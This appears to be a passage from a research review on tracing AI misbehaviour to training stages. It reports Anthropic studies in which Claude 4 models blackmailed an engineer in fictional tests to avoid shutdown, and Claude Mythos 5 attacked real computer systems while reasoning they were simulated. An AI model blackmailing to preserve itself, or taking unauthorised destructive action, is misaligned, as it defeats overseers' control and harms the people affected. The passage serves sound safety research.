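Even a clean comparison between SFT-only and production models, such as the one for Gemini, cannot rule out an earlier model's reinforcement learning as the original source. To check, a developer needs to know which model wrote each SFT answer. The developer could then repeat the fine-tuning with answers from a different teacher model, as Google DeepMind did.

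### Two investigations at Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also tried to trace a behaviour to a stage of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other tasks, or safety training had left a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, while the test gave the model tools and a goal.

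Their main evidence is that changing the model's expectations about AI helped. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. A remedy can work without addressing the original cause, so the researchers also followed four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning. Bad behaviour declined even in the version without the new documents. But this run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training on other tasks had contributed to the bad behaviour.

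The same work shows how much depends on the model that writes the training data. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 to generate examples of good ethical advice, because Opus was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. In another experiment, they fine-tuned on answers in which the model had resisted temptation in similar tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when they told the model to think carefully about ethics as it wrote the answers and removed that instruction before training. Selecting answers with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked worse than using an AI judge, apparently because the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations.

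In September 2026, Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a security test. The model had reasoned that the systems were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic looked for milder forms of this *biased reasoning* in the model's reinforcement learning and flagged 3.4 percent of episodes early in training and 2.0 percent late, so training did not seem to reward such reasoning consistently. The company found no single root cause.

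One decision that stood out was Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one was trained on early versions of tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. The other was trained without these tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the boundary tasks a mistake. But because the versions differed in two ways, comparing them can't separate the effect of the missing tasks from that of the penalty, which might also have encouraged the model to press on when it should have asked.

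A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and continued training with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the broader training and 4.1 in the released model, which came from the same checkpoint. The extra tasks probably helped, but the tendency was already present at the checkpoint and could have come from the first half of reinforcement learning or from an earlier stage.
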